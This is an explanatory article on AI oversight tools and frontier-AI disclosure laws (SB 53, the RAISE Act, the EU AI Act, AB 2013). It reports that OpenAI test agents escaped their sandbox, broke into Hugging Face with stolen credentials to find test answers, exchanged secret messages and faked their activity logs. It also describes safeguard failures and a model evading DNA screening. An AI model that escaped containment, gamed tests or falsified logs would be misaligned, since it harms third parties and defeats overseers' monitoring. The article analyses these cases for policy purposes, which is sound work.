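# Disclosure, transparency, verification and access in AI oversight

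## Four tools of oversight and how they differ

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people outside an AI company judge what the company builds and how it behaves. Regulators, business customers, insurers and researchers do this, as does, less formally, everyone affected by the results. They start at a disadvantage because the developer, the company that trains a model, has the training data, the internal test results, the logs and the staff who remember what went wrong. Outsiders can use the finished product and read what the developer chose to publish.

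A 2026 dispute illustrates the gap. In August, US Representative Casar led a demand for information about security incidents from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs of its models and reported three incidents. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions that, in his view, the company failed to answer fully, including which models and what period the runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. No one can settle either question without the company's logs.

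Four tools can narrow the gap: disclosure, transparency, verification and access. People often group them together, mostly under the word "transparency". *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorts 831 measures for reducing AI risk, collected from 13 published frameworks, into four categories. One category, "Transparency & Accountability", includes risk disclosure, verification mechanisms and controlled system access for vetted outsiders, while testing and auditing fall under operations. This is a sensible way to organize so many measures, but it is less useful to someone drafting a law, who has to decide which measures to require.

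### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art, so an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model as others improve.

An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterizes a model or the organization that runs it. It is often a scored set of questions or tasks. An audit is narrower. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, defines it as systematic evaluation against criteria set in advance. A researcher who explores how a chatbot responds, without first setting criteria, is evaluating it but not auditing it.

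Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Developers also publish longer risk reports, in which they argue how much danger their models pose and why. For each threat, Anthropic's February 2026 report covers how harm could occur, the models concerned, their capabilities and the company's countermeasures, and ends with an overall assessment.

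### What each tool is

Disclosure is the developer's act of stating something to a named recipient, such as a regulator or the public. It is complete once the statement arrives, whether or not anyone reads it. A law may specify the topics to be covered, but the developer still chooses what evidence to include.

Transparency is the condition in which outsiders can see and understand enough to judge the developer or its system. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes it as the property of being visible and easily understood. Being easily understood is harder to achieve. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), a paper on AI systems inside businesses, distinguishes being aware of something from the kind of knowledge that lets a person act. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) takes up a related point that Meijer made about public administration in 2014, that transparency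 may help accountability when somebody is capable of processing the information. A developer therefore cannot produce transparency alone, since it can publish a thousand pages of test logs from which readers learn nothing. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, likewise rejects the idea that transparency is only a matter of releasing technical details.

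In verification, someone other than the party making a claim tests it against evidence. Brundage and colleagues use the word only for specific claims, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. This restriction matters because a vague claim cannot be tested.

Access is the ability to examine a model, records, premises or staff directly, without relying on the developer's account of them. Access to a model ranges from black-box, where an evaluator sees only its inputs and outputs, to white-box, where the evaluator can also examine its internals. Access makes it possible to find things out, but doesn't establish anything by itself.

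| Tool | Who acts | Who receives | Who selects the evidence | What the recipient takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (an act) | The developer | A named recipient | The developer | That the statement is true and omits nothing important |
| Transparency (a condition) | The developer publishes; readers interpret | Anyone able to understand the material | Mostly the developer | That the visible part is accurate and typical of the rest |
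| Verification (a test) | Someone other than the claimant | Whoever relies on the claim | The tester, from whatever material is within reach | That the tester is competent and independent, and tested the system actually in use |
| Access (an ability to examine) | An outside evaluator | The evaluator first; others only if the evaluator may report | The evaluator, within the limits of the access | For the evaluator, that nothing relevant lay outside those limits; for everyone else, the evaluator's word |

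Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers and state what auditors must still assume at each one. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks working mostly through a model's ordinary interface and take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they spend months with internal documents and staff interviews, but still assume that the areas they sampled resemble the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving them. At the third, they have white-box access over several years, but rely on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. The fourth level should withstand determined cheating, though someone may still invent an evasion that nobody foresaw. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best current audits reached only the first level and that the top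 two levels were not yet feasible.

### One claim under all four tools

A developer might claim that "our safeguards stop this model from helping to make a biological weapon". This claim matters because the model may be able to help if the safeguards fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several major developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

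OpenAI disclosed a version of this claim in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* in July 2026. The company treats its three new models as highly capable in biology and chemistry and says its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". These safeguards include training the models to behave safely, classifiers that monitor the internal activity of two of the models and can interrupt an answer, scans of certain conversations, and automated searches for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Readers of the card learn which safeguards OpenAI built and that the company considers them sufficient.

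For the claim to be transparent, readers would also need the test data and enough detail to interpret it, including the number and kind of prompts, which safeguards were switched on, and what counted as a refusal. System cards vary in how much of this they provide. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed developers' biological-risk evaluations and found that readers could clearly interpret only the results of benchmarks (fixed questions graded by a program), usually because example questions were available. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the rest, readers could not tell what the measured performance corresponded to. Developers have good reason to withhold some details, because a full account of how a model might help someone make a weapon could itself help them do it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers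 already withhold details of their weapons scenarios for this reason.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, provided verification. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the largest of the three models, OpenAI's flagship that summer. Before release, SecureBio measured the model's capabilities with OpenAI's biological content filters off. One variant also lacked trained refusals. When asked for genetic sequences that could evade DNA suppliers' screening tools, this variant evaded one commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts, using a known method that a criminal would find inconvenient. The safeguarded version refused the task. After the model's limited release, SecureBio tested its safeguards with harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts. The model answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with more than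 90% for the best models.

A one-third failure rate on high-risk prompts is strong evidence against the claim that the safeguards stop the model from helping. OpenAI's own wording, "sufficiently minimize," is harder to test because it gives no rate. The company also argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps with a barrier at each, so one answered prompt is far from enough to produce a weapon. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test. A hypothesis is testable only if some result would count against it, and OpenAI did not specify one.

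Another limit of SecureBio's tests is that they measure how safeguards perform on the traffic a tester sends, and cannot show whether the safeguards run on everyone else's. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure, which Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block biological-weapons help did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. Roughly 50,000 people had that access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. When Anthropic searched the transcripts afterwards, it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate attack exercises, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The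 company still raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", because the February report had not considered these platforms.

Someone testing Claude through a public account could not have seen this gap. An evaluator with the configuration records, the raw transcripts and time with the engineers might have, though Anthropic's own staff had all of that and missed the problem for most of a year. What the public knows about the lapse comes from Anthropic's disclosure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, can demand an external review of these reports but, as The Next Web noted, had not done so.

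### How the tools come apart

A developer can provide one form of oversight without the others. If it files a safety plan confidentially with a regulator, it has disclosed the plan, but the public still cannot see it.

A published number that nobody has checked offers transparency without verification. For example, OpenAI reports using over 700,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, but readers cannot confirm the figure. Disclosures required by law can also be hard to verify. California's AB 2013 calls for high-level statistics on training data, such as the approximate number of data points and whether they include copyrighted material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds these too general for anyone to verify with access to the model alone.

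Access without transparency arises when an evaluator sees everything but may not repeat any of it. Milder arrangements are more common. When Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report, it removed passages that might aid misuse or were commercially sensitive, but it showed the full text to METR, an outside evaluation group, and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. Readers could not see the missing passages, but they had some assurance that an outsider had seen them.

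Access can also support verification and transparency. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied non-public material about its February 2026 argument that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and published its assessment.

### Permission and right

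METR and SecureBio both worked by permission. The developer invited them or agreed to a request, and it could have declined. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026. SecureBio says it asks for versions without safety filters and states in its public report when its access was too limited. An evaluator that depends on permission can do little else. Brundage and colleagues describe such access as governed by one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, with developers able to influence the timing, the scope and what is published. A contract binds the developer while it lasts, but the developer can refuse to sign another.

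An access right is legally different because the developer must admit the evaluator and cannot withdraw access at will. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a strong version of this right. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that they may interview a facility's personnel, and that challenge inspections can take place at short notice, at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal. No state has yet used the challenge procedure, perhaps because its existence deters cheating or because invoking it would be too damaging diplomatically. Anthropic's trust holds a comparable unused power on a much smaller scale.

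What a right of access covers matters as much as how binding it is. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concerns outside evaluators that a public authority would license or designate. Developers have been known to withhold or limit information about how they built their models, so the paper proposes that a mandate specify what evaluators may see. This would include training data, version records and error data from before release, as well as operating logs, complaints and interviews at the organizations that deploy the model. Much of this deployment information may not exist, because often nobody collects it, and a right to inspect records is of little use if they were never made. Anthropic's lapse came close to that situation. The flag had stopped the logging, and staff could reconstruct what the contractors had asked only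 from the raw transcripts.

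## Disclosure: what developers must report, and to whom

The first American laws on frontier AI rest mainly on disclosure duties and not on rights of access.

A disclosure duty has six parts: the event that triggers it, such as the release of a model or the discovery of an accident; what the developer must report; who receives the report; the deadline; the penalty for failing to report or reporting falsely; and a way to check whether the report is true. This last part is easy to leave out. A weakness in one part can undo the rest. For example, a $1 million fine for hiding an accident won't deter developers from hiding accidents that the legal definition doesn't cover.

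### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The act covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its requirements apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

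A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The framework must address ten topics, including the security of unreleased models and the use of outside assessors, but the company sets its own danger thresholds. The company must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

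Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new deployment, giving basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes doing so mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a very capable model in-house for months without publishing anything about it.

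Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but late amendments removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California State Assembly, 2025).

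Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, it must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary that does not show which company had which incident.

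SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but does not face this fine. The emergency office must review the incident reports it receives, but the statute does not empower it to inspect developers or require it to verify what they report. A developer may redact its published documents if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years.

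SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report violations or serious dangers to the attorney general. These employees may be the statute's best check on developers, since they can tell when a report was never sent. In August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

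### New York and the European Union

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill originally differed considerably from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two. Both require developers to publish risk frameworks and report safety incidents to state officials, an approach the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "trust but verify". New York's requirements take effect on January 1, 2027.

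The remaining differences concern deadlines, recipients and whistleblowers. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York requires an incident report within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and that the period can begin when a developer reasonably believes an incident occurred. Developers must also disclose their ownership structure. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, so New York has one less way to learn of incidents that companies fail to report. Reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

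The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose different information to different audiences. Under Article 53, they must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, or a national authority on request. They must also give a separate set of information to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

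A Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, adds a confidential model report. By the time it releases a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a description of the model, an account of how it assessed and reduced systemic risks, and an explanation of why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The public receives at most a summary, and only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce those risks.

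The EU's approach is nearly the reverse of California's. Under SB 53, the developer of a released model must publish a summary of its risk assessment but doesn't have to send the state a fuller version. In the EU, the AI Office receives the fuller argument, while the public may see little of it. The European report is more useful if the regulator has competent staff. If the regulator is slow or lacks expertise, California's approach at least lets outsiders examine the summary.

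Incident reporting deadlines under the Code depend on severity, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, including for giving it misleading information in response to a formal request. It can also seek access to the model itself, which gives it more power than any reporting duty does.

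### Training data under AB 2013

California has a second, older disclosure law. According to the legislative digest in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), this law requires a developer to post documentation about training data on its website before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available to Californians. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since the start of 2022. It applies regardless of the developer's revenue and includes no confidential channel to a regulator.

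During the bill's passage, opponents argued that its terms were vague and that disclosure would expose trade secrets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues, reports that legislators then replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", accepted general ranges in place of exact numbers of data points, and added exceptions for systems such as those that operate aircraft. Legislators did not assign enforcement to any agency.

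| Law | What becomes public | What goes to the authority in confidence | Incident deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework; release report with risk summaries | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incident reports | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
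| AB 2013 | High-level summary of training data | Nothing | None | $2,500 per violation, under a general law on unfair competition |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training content; sometimes a summary of the model report | Technical documentation on request; model reports; incident reports | 2 to 15 days, by severity | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

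### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack after switching off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models worked in a closed environment whose only route outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. They broke in, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on July 16, had stopped it days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

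The hack seems like exactly the kind of event a frontier AI law should bring to the state's attention, but on August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event.

Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces) counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Nobody has reported an injury from the break-in, so this clause doesn't apply, regardless of what the agents accessed.

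Loss of control of a frontier model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. July's events fit the description "loss of control" well, but they aren't reportable under this provision because they caused neither.

Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts. The conduct fits because the statutory list includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But the known damage was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in lost property.

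The definition's remaining clause does not require an injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This clause comes closest to covering the conduct of OpenAI's agents, which left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, as Mission Local reports from the outside investigation.

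KQED reads SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) likewise describes reportable incidents as those that arise outside an evaluation. The statute's exception is narrower. It appears only in the deception clause and covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. On that reading, the exception does not apply, and the case depends on whether the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and SB 53 leaves the first judgment to the developer.

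Legislators added at least part of the injury condition late. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes the words "death or bodily injury" to the final amendments, and the Assembly's analysis confirms that legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. One argument for a high threshold is that an office flooded with trivial reports may miss a serious one, and a spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But removing the injury condition from the loss-of-control clause would cover July's events without covering ordinary intrusions into AI companies' servers.

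The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to announce it, and learned more because OpenAI let outside investigators in. Later, Anthropic and Meta disclosed unauthorized access by their own systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these cases either. KQED points out that the remaining developers' silence is not evidence that they had no incidents.

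New York's shorter deadline would not have helped if its definition is the same. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, finds that the California and New York laws and the one Illinois enacted in July 2026 share their scope, definitions and core obligations, so all three probably have the same gaps. The European Code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the July events better, because it does not depend on anyone being hurt.

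According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has since asked for SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. A monitoring requirement alone would not make developers report what they find. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, addresses reporting more directly, saying that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

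### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

SB 53 failed in July because of its trigger, the condition that determines whether a developer must disclose. AB 2013 has a broad trigger, and its problems begin with the content of the disclosures. Shen and colleagues distinguish between gaps in such laws' specification, enforcement and impact.

A law has a specification gap when the disclosures it requires could not achieve its aim even if every developer complied perfectly. To locate such gaps, Shen and colleagues rank disclosures by how much of the training data they reveal. At the lowest level, the developer only describes the data. The description may cover the data's contents, such as sources, size and the presence of personal information, or its supply chain, such as who collected it and under what license. The next three levels give outsiders increasing access. With membership access,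 an outsider submits a document and learns whether it was in the training data. Subset access provides a portion or sample of the data, and full access provides all of it.

| Aim | Least disclosure that could serve it | Does AB 2013 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether a model's training data include personal information | Description of contents and collection | Yes |
| Learn whether one's own name or likeness was used | Membership access | No |
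| Learn whether one's own copyrighted work was used | Membership access | No |
| Judge whether the data represent a population | A large random sample, or full access | No |

A novelist who reads that a developer's datasets "may include" copyrighted material learns almost nothing about whether they contain her books. To find out, she would need to submit a book and be told whether it is in the data, but no current policy that Shen and colleagues examined requires this. Someone would then need access to the data to confirm that the answer was honest.

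Even the question "was this book in the data?" can be unclear. An inspector who searches the data for exact strings of words from the book would miss paraphrases and translations. Earlier research cited in the paper also found that language models can reproduce a text by stitching fragments together, even when its original word sequences are absent from the training data. A developer could therefore pass a string search and still sell a model that can reproduce the book.

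The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what companies are made to do. Advocates often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues consider the record of those labels poor. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled foods at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The agency had a large scientific staff, and vitamin content is much easier to measure than the contents of a training set.

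AB 2013 has weaker enforcement. The attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can use the same law, but they must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and they cannot collect civil penalties. An honest disclosure can also invite a copyright or privacy suit with far more at stake than a $2,500 penalty. A developer that weighs only the legal risk may therefore be better off keeping its disclosure vague.

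Early compliance has been largely consistent with those incentives. When AB 2013 took effect, OpenAI posted a short document listing general categories, such as public data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Google posted a similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services, though it acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item that the law lists. Shen and colleagues judged none of the three specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data or copyright. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued instead, arguing that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. It also argued that the law never makes clear how the information would help consumers, an objection close to the specification gap.

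The impact gap is that even an informative and true disclosure has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Consumers may not understand it, or may have no better product to switch to if every developer trains on much the same web data. Companies may also adapt in perverse ways. After US law required sesame to be labeled as an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting is less risky for a producer than missing a trace.

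### The case for disclosure duties

Despite these gaps, disclosure has advantages as a starting point. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which shaped SB 53, found "systemic opacity" in key areas and recommended policies that generate evidence for later rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. For example, a requirement that developers explain their safety tests still applies when the tests improve.

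The paperwork for disclosure is also cheap. For an earlier version of the RAISE Act, an AEI estimate put first-year compliance at 1,070 to 2,810 hours for a frontier developer, or roughly one full-time employee. Its author got these rough figures by asking language models to read the bill, and he offered them as a warning against dismissing the cost. Still, one employee is a small expense for a company with revenue above $500 million. The larger burdens are the ones xAI complained of, lost secrets and exposure to lawsuits, which an estimate of hours doesn't cover.

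The main reason to send reports to a government, and not only post them on a website, is early warning. An office that receives reports from every developer can notice patterns that no single company sees. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May 2026, about two months before the break-in became public. If developers had been required to report near misses too, the government could have learned of the activity while there was still time to ask questions.

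Finally, a legal duty adds a financial penalty for lying. Before SB 53, a developer that gave false reassurance in a system card mostly risked its reputation. Now a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or for failing to follow its own published framework. The second may matter more in practice, because an investigator can compare the framework's commitments with what the company did. Vague assurances are harder to punish, and the good-faith exception protects honest mistakes.

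Prosecutors also need people who can recognize a false statement about a model. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires will have the published documents and, if the attorney general investigates, the unredacted originals that developers must keep for five years.

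## Transparency: what the public can learn and do

Unlike an attorney general, members of the public such as journalists, virologists and parents of children who use chatbots have only what the developer publishes, and they cannot fine anybody. Publication can improve a developer's conduct only if someone with a stake in the matter finds the information, understands it and has a way to act on it. The developer must then change course because of what that person does or might do.

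In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) find a similar "chain of logic" behind most calls for transparency, in which observation leads to insight, and insight to the knowledge people need to govern a system. They consider this logic an inadequate basis for governing algorithms, because seeing a system differs from knowing how it works and because the logic depends on an audience that is competent, interested and ready to act.

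### From publication to a change of course

Sometimes people act on published information and the organization that published it changes in response. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, studies laws that make organizations publish specific facts in order to change specific behavior, which the book calls targeted transparency. One success it describes is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County must display. The grade is a single letter in the window, so a diner sees it while choosing where to eat, needs no training to read it and can walk to the next restaurant. The owner can see customers leaving and knows what would bring them back. The book concludes that information works when it fits into the routines of the people who use it and of the organizations that publish it.

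Few people regularly read system cards. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), doubt that better design would help much. They argue that mandated disclosure routinely fails, in mortgage forms, privacy policies and medical consent alike. Each document, they say, competes for attention with all the others, and a document detailed enough to support a good decision is too long for most people to read. This is a strong argument against expecting ordinary users to police AI developers by reading what they disclose, but a weaker one against publishing for specialists, who read test results as part of their work and can pass on what they learn.

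Even specialists rely on what companies publish. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts two lapses from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and in the meantime outsiders couldn't tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Both releases came before SB 53 took effect.

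Published material can also be hard to find. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) searched by hand for what six companies had made public on 100 subjects, while an AI agent built on Claude 4 ran its own search. For the average company, the agent found information on 13 subjects that the researchers had missed, but missed information on eight that they had found. The researchers had spent weeks looking, so a casual reader would presumably find much less. The agent also returned irrelevant material that experts had to remove. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this problem is probably the easiest to fix, though better searching can't find information that a developer didn't publish.

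The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that more information does not give people better grounds for trust unless they can assess it. Published test scores illustrate the problem. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat them. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader who sees a high score can't tell whether the model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

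Publication may also change what experts write down and how they decide. O'Neill warned that people who must justify themselves in public have an incentive to record reasons other than their real ones. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen worries that even honest experts may start acting only on reasons that outsiders can follow, and so lose part of the expertise that made them worth consulting. For example, an AI safety team might delay releases only when a score on a published benchmark crosses a threshold, and ignore an experienced tester's well-founded unease.

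A reader who finds and understands a problem still needs some leverage over the company. In the 2025 index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. These customers can also question a supplier before signing a contract, and buy from another. Four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored slightly below the overall average. But the explanation is plausible, and it implies that publication is least useful to people who cannot choose another provider, such as someone whose benefits claim an algorithm has flagged.

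Ananny and Crawford cite the political scientist Jonathan Fox's distinction between soft accountability, in which an institution must answer for its actions, and hard accountability, in which others can punish it or demand compensation. Publication alone offers soft accountability at most, though that is occasionally enough. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) note that in a handful of cases, audits exposing racial disparities in predictive policing led to public outcry, after which the operators suspended or substantially modified the systems. They warn that without some means of redress, transparency may not prevent harmful practices.

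Public disclosure seems to have only a weak influence on how frontier developers behave. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which gave no company a grade above C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments. Outsiders could notice this only because the original commitments were public, but publishing them did not stop the companies from weakening them.

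### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much information developers release about their models. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the developer discloses the amount of computing used in the final training run. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers score every indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgments and settled the rest by discussion. Companies can then contest their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points in 2025.

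| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports written by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by seven companies; researchers' search for the other six |

The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advised caution in comparing it with 2024. The method changed with each edition. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) attributes part of that year's rise in scores to new information that developers released because they were asked specific questions. The average company's report covered 16.6 indicators on which it had previously published nothing. For 2025, the researchers wrote 55 new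 indicators, tightened others and kept only nine unchanged. They also had to prepare reports for six companies, which scored about half as much as the companies that wrote their own.

The 17-point fall is therefore a poor measure of how much transparency declined, though some of the decline is real. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 and did not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to the results page of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

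Companies disclose the least about the data and computing used to build a model, how people use it, and its impact. On average, they earned 15% of the available points for the properties of their training data, 25% for data on how people use the model, 26% for computing and 29% for the model's impact. They earned 69% for their acceptable-use policies. Disclosure about safety falls in between. Only four of the 13 companies evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published evidence on how well their safeguards work.

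IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Developers disclose the least about computing for the models that probably used the most of it, and those models are also likely to pose the greatest risks of the kind that frontier regulation addresses.

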